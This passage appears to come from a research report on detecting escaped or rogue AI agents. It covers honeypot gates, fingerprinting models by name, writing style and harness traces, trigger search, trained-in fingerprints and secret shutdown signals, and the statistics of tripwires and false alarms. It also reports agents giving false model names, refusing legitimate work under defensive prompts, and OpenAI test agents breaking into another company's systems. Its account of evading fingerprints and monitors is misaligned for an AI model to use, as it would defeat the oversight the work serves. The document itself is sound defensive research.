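In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that release their contents only to visitors who answer questions. The title refers to a Biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced one word. One decoy is a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It appears to hold the keys for managing electricity substations, and a visit goes like this:

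1. The agent tries to open a session. The server replies that every client has to state which model it runs on.
2. The agent enters a name. The server rejects placeholders, badly formed names and names that agents often borrow from other models. It never shows an example of a valid name, because agents tend to copy the example.
3. The agent asks for a substation's keys. The server first asks for three short texts: an entry for the operator's log, a risk assessment, and a note on how to undo the change.
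4. Once it has accepted the last text, the server releases the fake keys.

An agent that wants the keys has a reason to answer, so the decoy doesn't rely on an injected instruction. Models such as Claude Opus 5 often recognise such instructions.

The researchers call each point where a visitor has to enter something a gate. A gate is useful if different agents enter different things, and they define its discriminative power as

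δ(g) = E[ TV( g(A_c), g(A_c′) ) ], averaged over all pairs c ≠ c′.

Here c is a configuration, meaning a model and its harness, and g(A_c) is the probability distribution over what an agent with that configuration might enter. TV is the total variation distance between two distributions, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It is 0 when the two agents have the same distribution and 1 when they have no possible entry in common.

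Suppose two agents must each enter a username at a gate. One enters "admin" 80 percent of the time and "root" 20 percent, while the other enters each half the time. The total variation distance between them is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If both agents are equally likely to visit, the best guess about which one logged in, based on a single login, is right (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 65 percent of the time, only a little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Agents can differ in far more ways when they write a paragraph of prose.

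Nobody knows the full probabilities for a real agent, so Pasquini and colleagues couldn't calculate δ for their traps. Instead they had Claude Opus 5 design a trap, ran simulated attacks on it, and asked another agent to sort the resulting logs by attacker. They also asked the attacking agents afterwards whether they had suspected a honeypot, and used the answers to revise the trap. The simulated attackers came from the same 15 models used in the final tests, so the traps may work less well on other models.

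### Taking the first valid name

Agents often enter a false name even when nobody has told them to. In the tests, agents declared a name more than once in 80 percent of runs and gave at least one false name in 32 percent of runs. Most of the false names were placeholders or the names of models that providers no longer offer. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models at some point entered the name of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

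The researchers found that they could usually identify the model by taking the first valid name in the log. A name is valid if it has the right format, refers to a language model and isn't on a list of commonly borrowed names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 entered six borrowed names, then its own, then another borrowed one, and the rule correctly picked the seventh. The rule identified the model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent for taking the first entry at face value.

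A declared name can also identify a model that the defender has never tested. When the researchers put a few traps on the public internet, one recorded DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. They had used neither in their experiments. But the list of borrowed names contains many retired models, so if an escaped agent were running on one of them, it might enter its true name and the rule would discard that name.

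### Comparing how models write

If there is no valid name, the classifier may still identify the model from the texts. It breaks each text into sequences of two to five characters within words, so that "log" yields "lo", "og" and "log". It counts the sequences and gives more weight to those that appear in few texts. This turns a text x into a long list of numbers, φ(x). The fingerprint f of a visit is the average of φ over everything the agent wrote.

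The defender also needs a template for each known model, T_m, which is the average fingerprint from several earlier visits by that model. The classifier then chooses the model m with the highest value of

cos( f − μ, T_m − μ ),

where μ is the average of all stored fingerprints. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Subtracting μ removes what the models have in common, such as the standard vocabulary of a risk assessment. To add a new model, the defender only has to record a few of its visits.

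Each of the 15 models attacked the traps from several harnesses, six times per combination. The tasks ranged from stealing credentials to estimating what access to the server was worth. The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the exact model. Random guessing would have been right about 7 percent of the time.

| Decoy | Declared name alone | Writing alone | Name, or writing if no valid name |
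|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk that approves changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login server | 84% | No texts collected | – |

The name clearly accounts for most of the combined method's accuracy. When the researchers tested the classifier on a new type of task, its accuracy on the tool server fell from 45 to 36 percent, but the combined method stayed at 91 percent. The classifier also recognised some models' writing more often than others', identifying Grok 4.6 in 81 percent of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 44 percent and GLM-5.3 in 21 percent.

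A developer only has to know whether the agent is its own, which is simpler than choosing among 15 models. But the classifier always picks the nearest template, so it would also assign a model to a visitor running an unknown one, or to a person who filled in the form. The developer would have to set a minimum similarity and measure how often visitors other than its own agent exceed it, which Pasquini and colleagues didn't do. The developer would also need separate evidence that the visitor was an agent, such as the response times that Palisade Research measured at its honeypot.

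### When the agent gives a false name

Pasquini and colleagues told six models never to reveal their identity and to give the name of a particular other model when asked. They complied in 92 percent of runs. The accuracy of identifying a model from the name it declared fell from 95 to 8 percent. The combined method did no better, because it accepts any valid name.

The classifier could still identify the agents from their writing alone: its accuracy was 81 percent without the instruction and 77 percent with it. Both figures are higher than in the main test, probably because this test used fewer models and a single task, and because the classifier had already seen all the models, harnesses and tasks involved.

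The researchers then made the combined method accept a name only if they had a template for that model, which brought its accuracy on the disguised agents back to 79 percent. They had deliberately chosen fake names for which they had no templates, and a developer can't count on a disguised agent using such a name. The instruction also concerned only the name, so the test doesn't show how recognisable an agent would be if it tried to change its style.

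A developer that keeps its model's recent output can also search it for the exact text that the visitor typed into the decoy, which other defenders cannot do. A match would identify the session and account. If the text strongly resembled the model's writing but appeared nowhere in the records, someone might be running a copy of the weights elsewhere. The check takes little effort and doesn't depend on the name the agent gives, though nobody in these studies has tried it.

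### Marks that the harness leaves

The harness has little influence on how a model writes, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for other evidence of which harness an agent uses. They read the source code of about twenty harnesses and listed settings that affect what a server receives.

| Setting | How harnesses differ | Evidence at the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret masking | Which passwords and keys they hide from the model | Which planted credential the agent uses, and in what form |
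| Time limits | Whether they stop a slow command or leave it running, and when | When the connection closes or the next request arrives |
| Output cuts | How much text they keep, and from which end | Which planted markers turn up in later requests |
| Parallel calls | Whether commands from the same step run together or in turn | Whether requests overlap |
| Old tool output | When they remove it from the context | The agent fetches the same file again |

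One trap uses three of these settings. It is a fake system for updating a group of servers, with a log that leaks three credentials: a password inside a web address, a two-part signed token and a three-part signed token. Hermes Agent hides both tokens from the model but shows the password. OpenClaw hides the password and the three-part token. OpenCode and Claude Code show everything. Every agent therefore sees at least one usable credential, and the one it uses narrows down which harness it is running in.

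Before retrying a failed update, the agent has to check several machines. Each check takes a second or two, so the requests overlap if the harness runs the checks at the same time. The agent then asks the server to retry the update, and the server waits 150 seconds before it answers. The agent has no reason to expect a delay, so it usually leaves the harness's default time limit in place.

Each observation fits a set of possible harnesses, and the researchers keep only those that appear in every set. If the credential fits harnesses A and B and the time limit fits B and C, they keep only B. An observation can point to a harness that has never visited the trap before, as long as somebody has read its code.

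The method identified the correct harness in 92 percent of runs across Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. In 44 percent of runs the evidence was unambiguous, and the identification was always correct. In most of the others, the researchers had to rely on signs that the model, rather than the harness, could have produced, for example by setting its own time limit or asking for one command at a time. These signs misled them in three runs, and three more runs were too short to identify the harness. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its 96 percent identification rate may partly reflect that model's habits.

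Recognising a public harness such as Claude Code does little to identify who is running it. A developer's internal harness would be more useful for this, because the developer could mark it with an unusual time limit or an unusual way of shortening secrets. Such a mark would barely affect honest work, and a decoy could use it to recognise the harness without showing the model any suspicious text. The mark would be lost once the agent, or a stolen copy of its weights, ran in another harness.

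### Shell commands and browsing habits

Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), identifies the family of model behind an attack from the commands the agent types on a honeypot, even if the agent never fills in a form. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Trace identified the correct family in 98 percent of sessions.

Trace had an easier task, so that figure doesn't show that it is more accurate than the traps in *Say Shibboleth*. Trace had to choose among seven models, each from a different family, in one hacking exercise, and its test sessions resembled the ones it had learned from. *Say Shibboleth* had to distinguish 15 models, including close relatives such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, in several harnesses and on unfamiliar tasks. Trace has the practical advantage of not needing the agent's cooperation. The remote login trap in *Say Shibboleth* also records every command,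 but its designers have not yet tried to identify models from those commands.

Websites can collect similar evidence. *FP-Agent* compared seven browsing agents with human users who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another, but technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared them. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) assumes the website already knows that a visitor is an agent, and uses the agent's actions and their timing to distinguish 14 models. It also leaves out one agent at a time during training to test whether the classifier labels it as unknown. A developer would need the same test before concluding that an intruder was its own model.

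Studies of web agents differ in what they identify. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three open-source agent programs on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and looked for differences in their encrypted connections, web requests and clicks. Because the model was the same, such differences identify the program rather than the model, and an escaped model could be running in any program.

Another approach, used in *AgentTrace* (2026), is to have an agent copy ambiguous strings into tools with strict input rules and identify the model from how it repairs the resulting errors, even if it claims to be a different one. The tester has to give the agent its instructions, so the method suits a developer who suspects that a commercial service is secretly running the developer's model, but not a defender facing an intruder that takes its instructions from somebody else.

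Any behavioural fingerprint could mistake a rival's model for an escaped copy of the developer's own if the rival's model was distilled from it, meaning trained on its output. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that ten coding agents were identifiable by their habits, but also that similar models, and models distilled from one another, behave more alike. To tell a distilled model from an escaped copy, the developer needs something that a model doesn't pass on through its ordinary output.

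### Finding a trigger in an unchanged model

A developer could identify its own model with an input that makes that model, and no other, give a particular answer. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) search for such inputs without changing the model.

They start with a request for a random number of, say, four digits, and choose the number they want to receive. Then they append a string of tokens s to the request x and adjust it to minimise

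L(s) = −log P(y | x, s),

where y is the answer containing the chosen number. The loss L is close to zero when the model is almost certain to give that answer. Gradients, which require access to the weights, suggest which tokens to replace. The program tries some of the replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this 1,500 times. The finished string looks like gibberish, and another model that reads it should still pick a number more or less at random.

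At first, the search tended to produce strings that contained the answer in disguise, for instance as a number word in another language, which led other models to give it too. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 words associated with numbers. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this reduced the rate at which other models gave the chosen number from 3.82 to 0.13 percent.

When the chosen number had four digits, the target models gave it 95 to 100 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate was at most 0.2 percent. Using five digits made accidental matches rarer, but two of the three target models gave the chosen number only about 76 percent of the time. The method also distinguished related models, since a string that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never made the 13-billion-parameter model from the same family give the chosen number.

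A developer could use three different strings and require at least two correct answers. If the results are independent, this raises the weakest of the four-digit rates from 95.2 percent to 99.3 percent and lowers the false-positive rate from 0.2 percent to about 1 in 83,000.

The method also helps a developer whose weights have been stolen, because the developer can search for the strings after the theft, using its own copy of the model. The developer doesn't have to plant a secret beforehand, so there is no record of one to leak with the model.

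But Gubri and colleagues tested it by asking chatbots directly. An intruding agent would encounter the request in tool output, after thousands of tokens of other text and under instructions the developer has never seen. In the tests, some changes to the system prompt were enough to make the strings fail. An agent asked for a random number might also generate it with a script, in which case the model's preference wouldn't affect the answer. The strings also look so odd that a filter or a wary agent may notice them. The target models were small and date from 2023, so it is unknown whether the search works on a current model in the middle of a job. That model's developer could find out by testing it in-house.

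### Training a response into the weights

A developer can create a trigger instead of searching for one, by training the model to reliably answer a secret question q with a secret answer r. People who publish models use this technique, called model fingerprinting, to prove that a product runs on their model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, list what a good fingerprint needs. It mustn't make the model worse at its normal work, other models mustn't give the same answer, it should survive changes to the weights, and the question shouldn't attract attention.

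The developer can add fingerprints after all its other training and check that they work. To identify an escaped agent, the fingerprints must also survive later changes to its weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes further training, or fine-tuning, as the main test of durability. Researchers typically fine-tune a marked model on 6,000 to 52,000 ordinary questions and answers, then count how many secret questions still get the secret answer.

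Results on whether planted marks survive fine-tuning vary widely. In an early test, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) marked 11 models and produced 51 fine-tuned versions of them. Marks based on short triggers faded more easily than marks based on longer ones. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased a scheme called Chain&Hash, and *DNF* (2026) gives a survival rate of 0 percent for what appears to be the same scheme. However, instructional fingerprints survived fully in *DNF* but were unreliable in *KinGuard*. The two papers used different training set-ups, and each was comparing a rival's method with its own.

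*DNF* attributes the difference in durability to how unusual the question is. Ordinary training changes how a model responds to ordinary sentences, so it easily overwrites a secret question phrased as an ordinary sentence but mostly leaves alone one made of rare tokens. *FPEdit* (2025) found the same pattern when combining a marked model with an unmarked one. A fingerprint made from glitch tokens survived every mixture, but it made the model worse at other tasks, and its garbled text was easy to detect.

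Planting many marks also helps when some are lost. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) put 8,192 fingerprints into Llama 3 models and found that close to half survived fine-tuning. If a developer tests ten of them at random, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9 percent. Each question the developer asks may reveal a fingerprint, but with thousands available, the developer can avoid using any of them twice.

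Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, does less damage to fingerprints. A thief without much computing power might quantize a model just to run it. The fingerprints in *FPEdit* survived quantization almost perfectly, and those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also remained effective. Mixing in another model's weights does more harm. In *CTCC* (2025), fingerprints faded as the marked model's share of the mixture fell, although *KinGuard* kept close to 100 percent of its fingerprints after merging with a mathematics model.

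These tests used small models and ordinary fine-tuning by someone who wasn't trying to remove the marks. When Nasery and colleagues assumed a hostile host with full control of the weights, they evaded all the marks in eight of ten schemes and most of them in the other two. A thief with a stolen copy, or a capable escaped agent, would have the same control. Trained-in fingerprints are therefore good evidence of an agent's origin when they appear, but their absence doesn't show that the agent belongs to somebody else.

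A model that answers a question about its mark in a chat may also fail to react to a phrase buried in an agent's work. The best evidence on this comes from research on sabotage. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), from Microsoft, describes an attack that plants a trigger in an agent's model by altering fewer than ten neurons. In a model with eight billion parameters, the trigger worked in at least 98.8 percent of test runs that contained the chosen text, wherever it appeared in the context, and never went off in runs without it. A developer could presumably plant a harmless response in the same way, such as a request for a particular page on a decoy server, which would reveal the mark even when the agent isn't chatting with anybody.

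Even a perfect fingerprint shows only which model an intruder runs on, not whether it has gone rogue. A developer that sells access to its model has many customers whose agents would respond in the same way, and some of those customers may be using them to attack networks on purpose. The developer could reduce the confusion by training one secret answer into the copy its own staff use and a different one into the copy it serves to customers. An intruder's answer would then show which copy it came from.

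### A shutdown signal for the developer alone

A developer could also train its model to end its task whenever it reads a particular signal, and keep that signal secret. Because the response would be in the weights, it wouldn't depend on the developer's filter or harness, unlike the response to Anthropic's test string.

Behaviour trained into the weights can be hard to override with instructions. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) trained several versions of a model to run a hidden routine at the start of each session, then tested four prompts ordering them not to. The routine ran in all 20 combinations of version and prompt. A shutdown response might be just as hard to override if an escaped agent received new instructions, although retraining the weights could still remove it.

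The developer would also have to get the signal to an agent whose location it doesn't know. It could put the signal in decoys or on websites the agent is likely to visit, but honest copies of the model might read it there too. The developer would also have to keep every description of the signal out of the model's training data, or the agent might recognise it.

The signal is hard to keep secret once it has been used, because the text remains in the agent's history, where whoever runs the machine can read it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a planted trigger is a reusable vulnerability in every copy of the model, though the party who plants it may think that secrecy gives it control. Anyone who learned the signal could stop a hospital's agents or the ones guarding a company's network. *Model-as-a-Trojan* similarly argues that any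 prompt text able to switch off behaviour in the weights would be a remote kill switch, and so a vulnerability.

Ordinary software can solve part of this problem with a digital signature. The hidden code that someone slipped into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2024 ran only commands signed with a secret key, so reading the code wasn't enough to let anyone else use it. A language model that has learned a shutdown phrase from examples recognises the phrase, whoever supplies it. A developer could train in many phrases, use each only once, and filter out any that had become known in its own harnesses. Customers who run the model in other harnesses would remain exposed until they filtered out those phrases too.

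A leaked fingerprint would do much less harm than a leaked shutdown signal. Someone who learns a fingerprint's secret question and answer could make another model imitate the developer's, which might mislead an investigation but couldn't stop anyone's work. A developer would therefore do better to start with harmless responses that identify the model, and to plant a shutdown signal only in copies that it alone runs and could quickly replace.

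In *Lazare, veni foras*, scanners built by AI agents flagged 91.4 percent of the altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the others. A thief with the weights could run such a scan and learn that the model probably contains a trigger. Either kind of trigger would also complicate the developer's own security checks, because staff scanning for triggers that a saboteur might have planted would have to work out whether each one they found was the developer's.

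## Detection rates, false alarms and the time an alarm buys

A tripwire has to go off before anyone can identify an intruder. Any one tripwire may fail, so a developer would plant many. The chance that at least one works depends on whether agents that avoid the first also tend to avoid the rest. Each extra tripwire also gives honest agents another chance to set off a false alarm.

### How the chances combine

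As noted earlier, if each of n traps works on an agent with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues applied this formula to an attacker that tried to filter out their traps. Each trap had a 14.19 percent chance (p) of working against that attacker, which gives a 78.35 percent chance that at least one of ten traps works.

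Independence means that an agent's results on nine traps do not help predict its result on the tenth. At the opposite extreme, 14.19 percent of agents fall for every trap and the rest fall for none, so ten traps catch the same 14.19 percent that one trap would.

A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It gives each agent its own probability of falling for a trap, with an average of p across agents. The correlation ρ between one agent's results on any two traps measures how much agents differ. An agent that has avoided k traps is probably one of the warier ones, so its chance of falling for the next drops to

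p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the chance of catching an agent that has evaded all earlier traps is 14.2 percent at the first trap, 9.9 percent at the second and 2.9 percent at the tenth. The ten traps catch about 47 percent of agents. Catching 78 percent of agents would take about 170 traps.

| Traps the agent meets | Independent | Correlation 0.3 | Same agents always fall |
|---|---|---|---|
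| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 53% | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 47% | 14% |
| 30 | 99% | 62% | 14% |

The 0.3 is only an example. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai on the study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, provides data for a rough estimate of the real figure. The study showed 21 models text that an attacker might come across and asked what they would attack. Each model fell for between 61 and 92 percent of the traps. If models differed only in these overall rates, the correlation would be about 0.05, much closer to independence than to perfect correlation.

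Differences in agents' instructions could push it higher. In *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Cox (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help attacking a set of cloud resources, and the model reversed its advice after a reminder that one of them might be a honeypot. If some operators warn their agents and others don't, the warned agents will probably avoid many traps and the rest will avoid few.

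The 78 percent overstates the chance of an alarm because Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also count a trap as successful when it only delays or stops the agent. The formula also assumes that the agent reaches every trap. If it reaches each of the ten only half the time, the figure falls to 52 percent.

### Why copies of one model behave alike

A developer's agents may all run on the same weights, unlike the mix of attackers a network owner faces. The weights and the text in the context window determine the probability of each next token, so copies that read the same file in the same situation differ only in which tokens are randomly chosen. If the model ignores a certain decoy 98 percent of the time, nearly every copy will ignore it.

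Several studies have measured how often copies make the same mistakes:

- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The number of independent answers that n correlated ones are worth is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1.
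- Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three copies of a model work out a teammate's intentions or habits. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 percent of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 9 percent of the time. With independent errors, that would have happened 0.15 percent of the time.
- Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both ran on the same Mistral model and at least one failed, both failed 90 percent of the time. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap.

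Mixing models doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

These studies tested estimates and teamwork, so applying their results to traps is an inference. If it holds, a developer's traps will catch either nearly every copy of its model or almost none. Suppose the model always falls for one kind of trap in seven and never for the other six. Planting a useless kind in more places would not help. Ten kinds chosen at random will include at least one that works about 78 percent of the time, and that trap will catch every copy that reaches it. The rest of the time, every copy will get past all ten.

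This makes the developer's ability to test traps on its own model beforehand unusually valuable.

### One rogue among 100,000 sessions

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 sessions a day, one of them is rogue, and the tripwires detect a rogue session 80 percent of the time. Each day, they raise on average 0.8 true alarms and a number of false alarms equal to 99,999 times the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
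|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 44% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, staff would investigate about 125 false alarms for each rogue agent they found. If each investigation took half an hour, the roughly 100 alarms a day would take about 50 hours. Perfect detection would raise the share of true alarms only from 0.8 to 1 percent. If a session went rogue once a year instead of once a day, even a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent would produce about 365 false alarms for each rogue session.

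A developer could require an agent to touch two decoys before the alarm goes off. If honest sessions touched each decoy 0.1 percent of the time, independently, one would touch both about once every ten days. But an honest agent that has to list every password on a server will read both decoys in the same session, so false alarms could be much more frequent. Waiting until an agent tries to log in with a decoy password would be safer, since most audits have no reason to do that.

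The developer can measure the tripwire's false-alarm rate on ordinary work. As a rule of thumb, if the tripwire raises no alarms in N honest sessions, its false-alarm rate is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 such sessions, the developer can conclude only that the rate is below 0.03 percent, which could still mean 30 false alarms a day. Getting the bound below 0.001 percent takes 300,000 sessions without an alarm, which is about three days of this developer's work.

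### Hidden phrases at a conference

Published error rates from traps in real use are scarce. The best documented case is ICML, a large machine-learning conference, which in 2026 looked for reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model reading it to include both phrases in the review.

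The check caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the conference's total, written by 506 people. A person looked at each one in case the reviewer had only been pointing out the hidden text. The organisers then rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

That figure is so low because the organisers chose the phrases at random. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* and point out that a detector trained on typical AI prose will repeatedly accuse an honest person who happens to write that way. A reviewer's style can't affect a random draw, but the list of possible phrases still has to be long. One version prescribed the first five words of the review and had 1,200 possible openings, so 10,000 honest reviews could contain about eight accidental matches.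 Another asked for an invented citation and had 109,989 possibilities, which reduces the expected number of matches to below 0.1.

A good text classifier makes more errors than this. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the Pangram classifier marked 12 of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022 as partly edited by AI. Hardly anyone was using AI tools for this then, so its false-alarm rate was roughly 0.1 percent. At that rate, the 80,000 or so reviews that ICML's figures imply would lead to about 80 false accusations.

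Much less is known about how many offenders the hidden phrases missed. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. But the method was public for almost the entire review period, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that it isn't difficult to get around.

A developer could likewise draw a decoy username at random from billions of possibilities, so that nobody would log in with it by chance. ICML had an easier task, though, because it had forbidden these reviewers to use a language model. A developer's honest agents are supposed to read files, and some will come across the username and perhaps try it, which would cause false alarms that the 0.0001 figure doesn't cover.

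### Fourteen minutes to act, eight minutes' warning

A true alarm is useful only if it leaves time to respond. In June 2026, Tracebit published a test in which ten leading models attacked an Amazon cloud account containing ordinary decoys, such as secrets and storage folders that no one should open. Brucato (2026) reports in *Webinar* that the agents took an average of 14 minutes to become administrator across 951 runs. Another post by Tracebit gives 14 minutes as the time the top models took to reach a critical action.

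In 95.9 percent of the runs in which an agent compromised the account, a decoy raised the alarm first; in the rest, the defender got no warning in time. The median warning came eight minutes before the first critical action.

Tracebit calls eight minutes uncomfortably short, because somebody has to notice the alarm, understand it and contain the agent while it keeps working. Agents are also still getting faster. In the company's October experiment on deceptive traps, agents facing only ordinary decoys reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs. Some objectives were easier than becoming administrator, but an alarm in those 41 runs could have given at most five minutes' warning.

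A developer whose agent is still running in its own harness has much less of a problem, because the harness can pause the session as soon as the alarm goes off. Automatic pauses also make false alarms easier to tolerate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, 100 honest sessions a day would have to wait for someone to check them, but that is much less disruptive than treating each one as a break-in. If an agent has escaped to someone else's server, the developer may have to find the server's owner and persuade them to act, and eight minutes probably won't be enough.

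### What special traps add to ordinary decoys

An ordinary decoy works without invisible characters, glitch tokens or forbidden subjects. Cox, a co-founder of Tracebit, describes the logic as "We put this resource here, no-one should have read it". If such decoys already give warning in 95.9 percent of compromising runs, traps designed for language models can add at most 4.1 percentage points in that setting. In Tracebit's July test of refusal triggers, every run that completed an attack also touched the decoy, though not necessarily beforehand, so these traps could add even less to the detection rate.

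*Hacking the Hackers* also supports using simple bait. Models fell for 78.5 percent of the traps, compared with 37 percent for the 47 human attackers in the original study. The models took obvious bait, such as exposed passwords and keys, 83 to 100 percent of the time. When a model wrote that something looked like a trap, it still attacked it 73.4 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98 percent of its answers and Llama 4 Maverick in 10 percent, but they fell for them at similar rates, 73 and 68 percent.

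Attacking a suspected trap had no consequences for the models in this test, because they only marked lines of text. A live agent with instructions to stay hidden might be more careful. Horizon3.ai, like Tracebit, sells security products.

Ordinary decoys have limits. The human attackers went after real weaknesses 22 percent less often when a decoy was present, but the models showed no such drop and attacked both the decoy and the real target. Tracebit's *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* concedes that an AI attacker can search large amounts of data for signs of a decoy, such as a credential nobody has used for six months. Someone therefore has to keep the decoys looking like the real resources around them.

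The clearest benefit of special traps is extra time. In the October experiment, no agent reached an objective in the first five minutes of any of the 70 runs with all nine traps, although Tracebit calls this comparison exploratory. Encrypted files that took work to crack raised GLM's average time to its first objective from 4 to 31 minutes, but the agent still succeeded in all ten runs. With all nine traps, OpenAI's Astra spent 81 minutes per run instead of 9, and the average cost of a run rose from $5.55 to $21.77.

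A developer that traps its own agent has to pay that bill itself, instead of leaving it to an attacker. It also gains little from the delay if it can pause its agents. Both test conditions included ordinary decoys, so Tracebit's results don't show whether the special traps raised any alarms that the ordinary ones would have missed. For detection, a developer would do best to start with ordinary decoys and add hidden usernames or similar marks where it needs to know whether an agent set off the alarm.

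### Honest agents and strangers

A trap that stops or deceives agents can also harm honest ones, even if no alarm goes off. For example, an honest agent checking an account for weaknesses might believe Tracebit's fake security report about decoys and leave a real vulnerability unfixed, and no one would notice until an attacker found it.

It can be just as hard to diagnose why an agent has stopped. Bau Lab (2026) describes a case in which a provider's content restrictions blocked an agent's legitimate tasks on politically sensitive subjects. The user saw only a truncated answer and an "unknown error". If an honest agent came across a refusal trigger by accident, its user could be equally unable to tell why it stopped.

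Honest agents also touch decoys by mistake, and some models do so more than others. AI Accelerator Institute's *The canary test AI agents keep failing* reports on a test that offered agents fake tools. Models that chose more of the fake tools also tended to complete fewer tasks correctly, with a correlation of −0.34. An alarm on a fake tool may therefore come from an agent that chose its tools poorly rather than from a rogue one.

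A developer could try to protect its honest agents by training or instructing them to distrust planted text, but this can make them less useful. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added reminders to HackingBuddyGPT, a simpler attack program, to follow its original instructions, it refused in 88 percent of cases, often blocking legitimate work. Putting special markers around untrusted text led to refusals in 73.3 percent of cases. The same protection would make a rogue agent harder to trap, because it runs on the same model as the honest agents.

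People can also find the traps. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document. He assumed that the paper's authors were trying to manipulate the review and rejected the paper. He reversed the decision after finding the same kind of text in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have realised their mistake. An employee who finds a planted order on a company server might similarly report a break-in or blame a colleague.

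On the public internet, most visitors to a trap would be strangers. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* describes how some websites set such traps for any unwelcome bot, even one that isn't attacking them. Refusal triggers that a developer leaves on public pages to stop an escaped agent could also stop an assistant that is booking a train ticket or reading a page aloud to a blind user. The assistant's owner would have done nothing wrong and would have no easy way to find out what happened. A decoy that only records visits would do much less harm, but strangers' agents would still cause false alarms.

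### Running code on another party's machine

Some traps persuade an agent to run the defender's code on the machine where the agent is working. All three attack programs that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested ran such code at least once. The active mode of Mantis works the same way, and Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender who gains control like this could identify the attacker, shut the attack down or move into the attacker's network. They acknowledge "legal and ethical complexities", and they kept their experiments inside isolated machines.

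In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone's computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act does much the same. Neither gives the victim of an attack a general right to strike back. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 to allow some countermeasures didn't pass. The defence that the intruding agent ran the code of its own accord seems weak, since the defender wrote the code to gain access that the machine's owner never gave.

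The machine may also belong to someone uninvolved in the attack. Intruders often work from computers they have already broken into, and an escaped agent may do the same, in which case a counterattack would hit another of its victims. Owning the model does not give a developer the right to enter someone else's server where a copy is running.

Code that runs only on the defender's own machine avoids this problem. The fake script for switching off security software is an example, because it runs on the server the agent has broken into. A developer can use such a script on its own systems and, with permission, on a partner's.

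## Whether the tripwires would catch one's own escaped agent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, so the case is closer to the problem a developer would face than the tests on attackers' programs are. OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed timelines of where the agents went, so it is possible to examine where a decoy might have caught them.

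### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent could hack. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret value. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents had no direct internet connection but could download software packages through an internal service.

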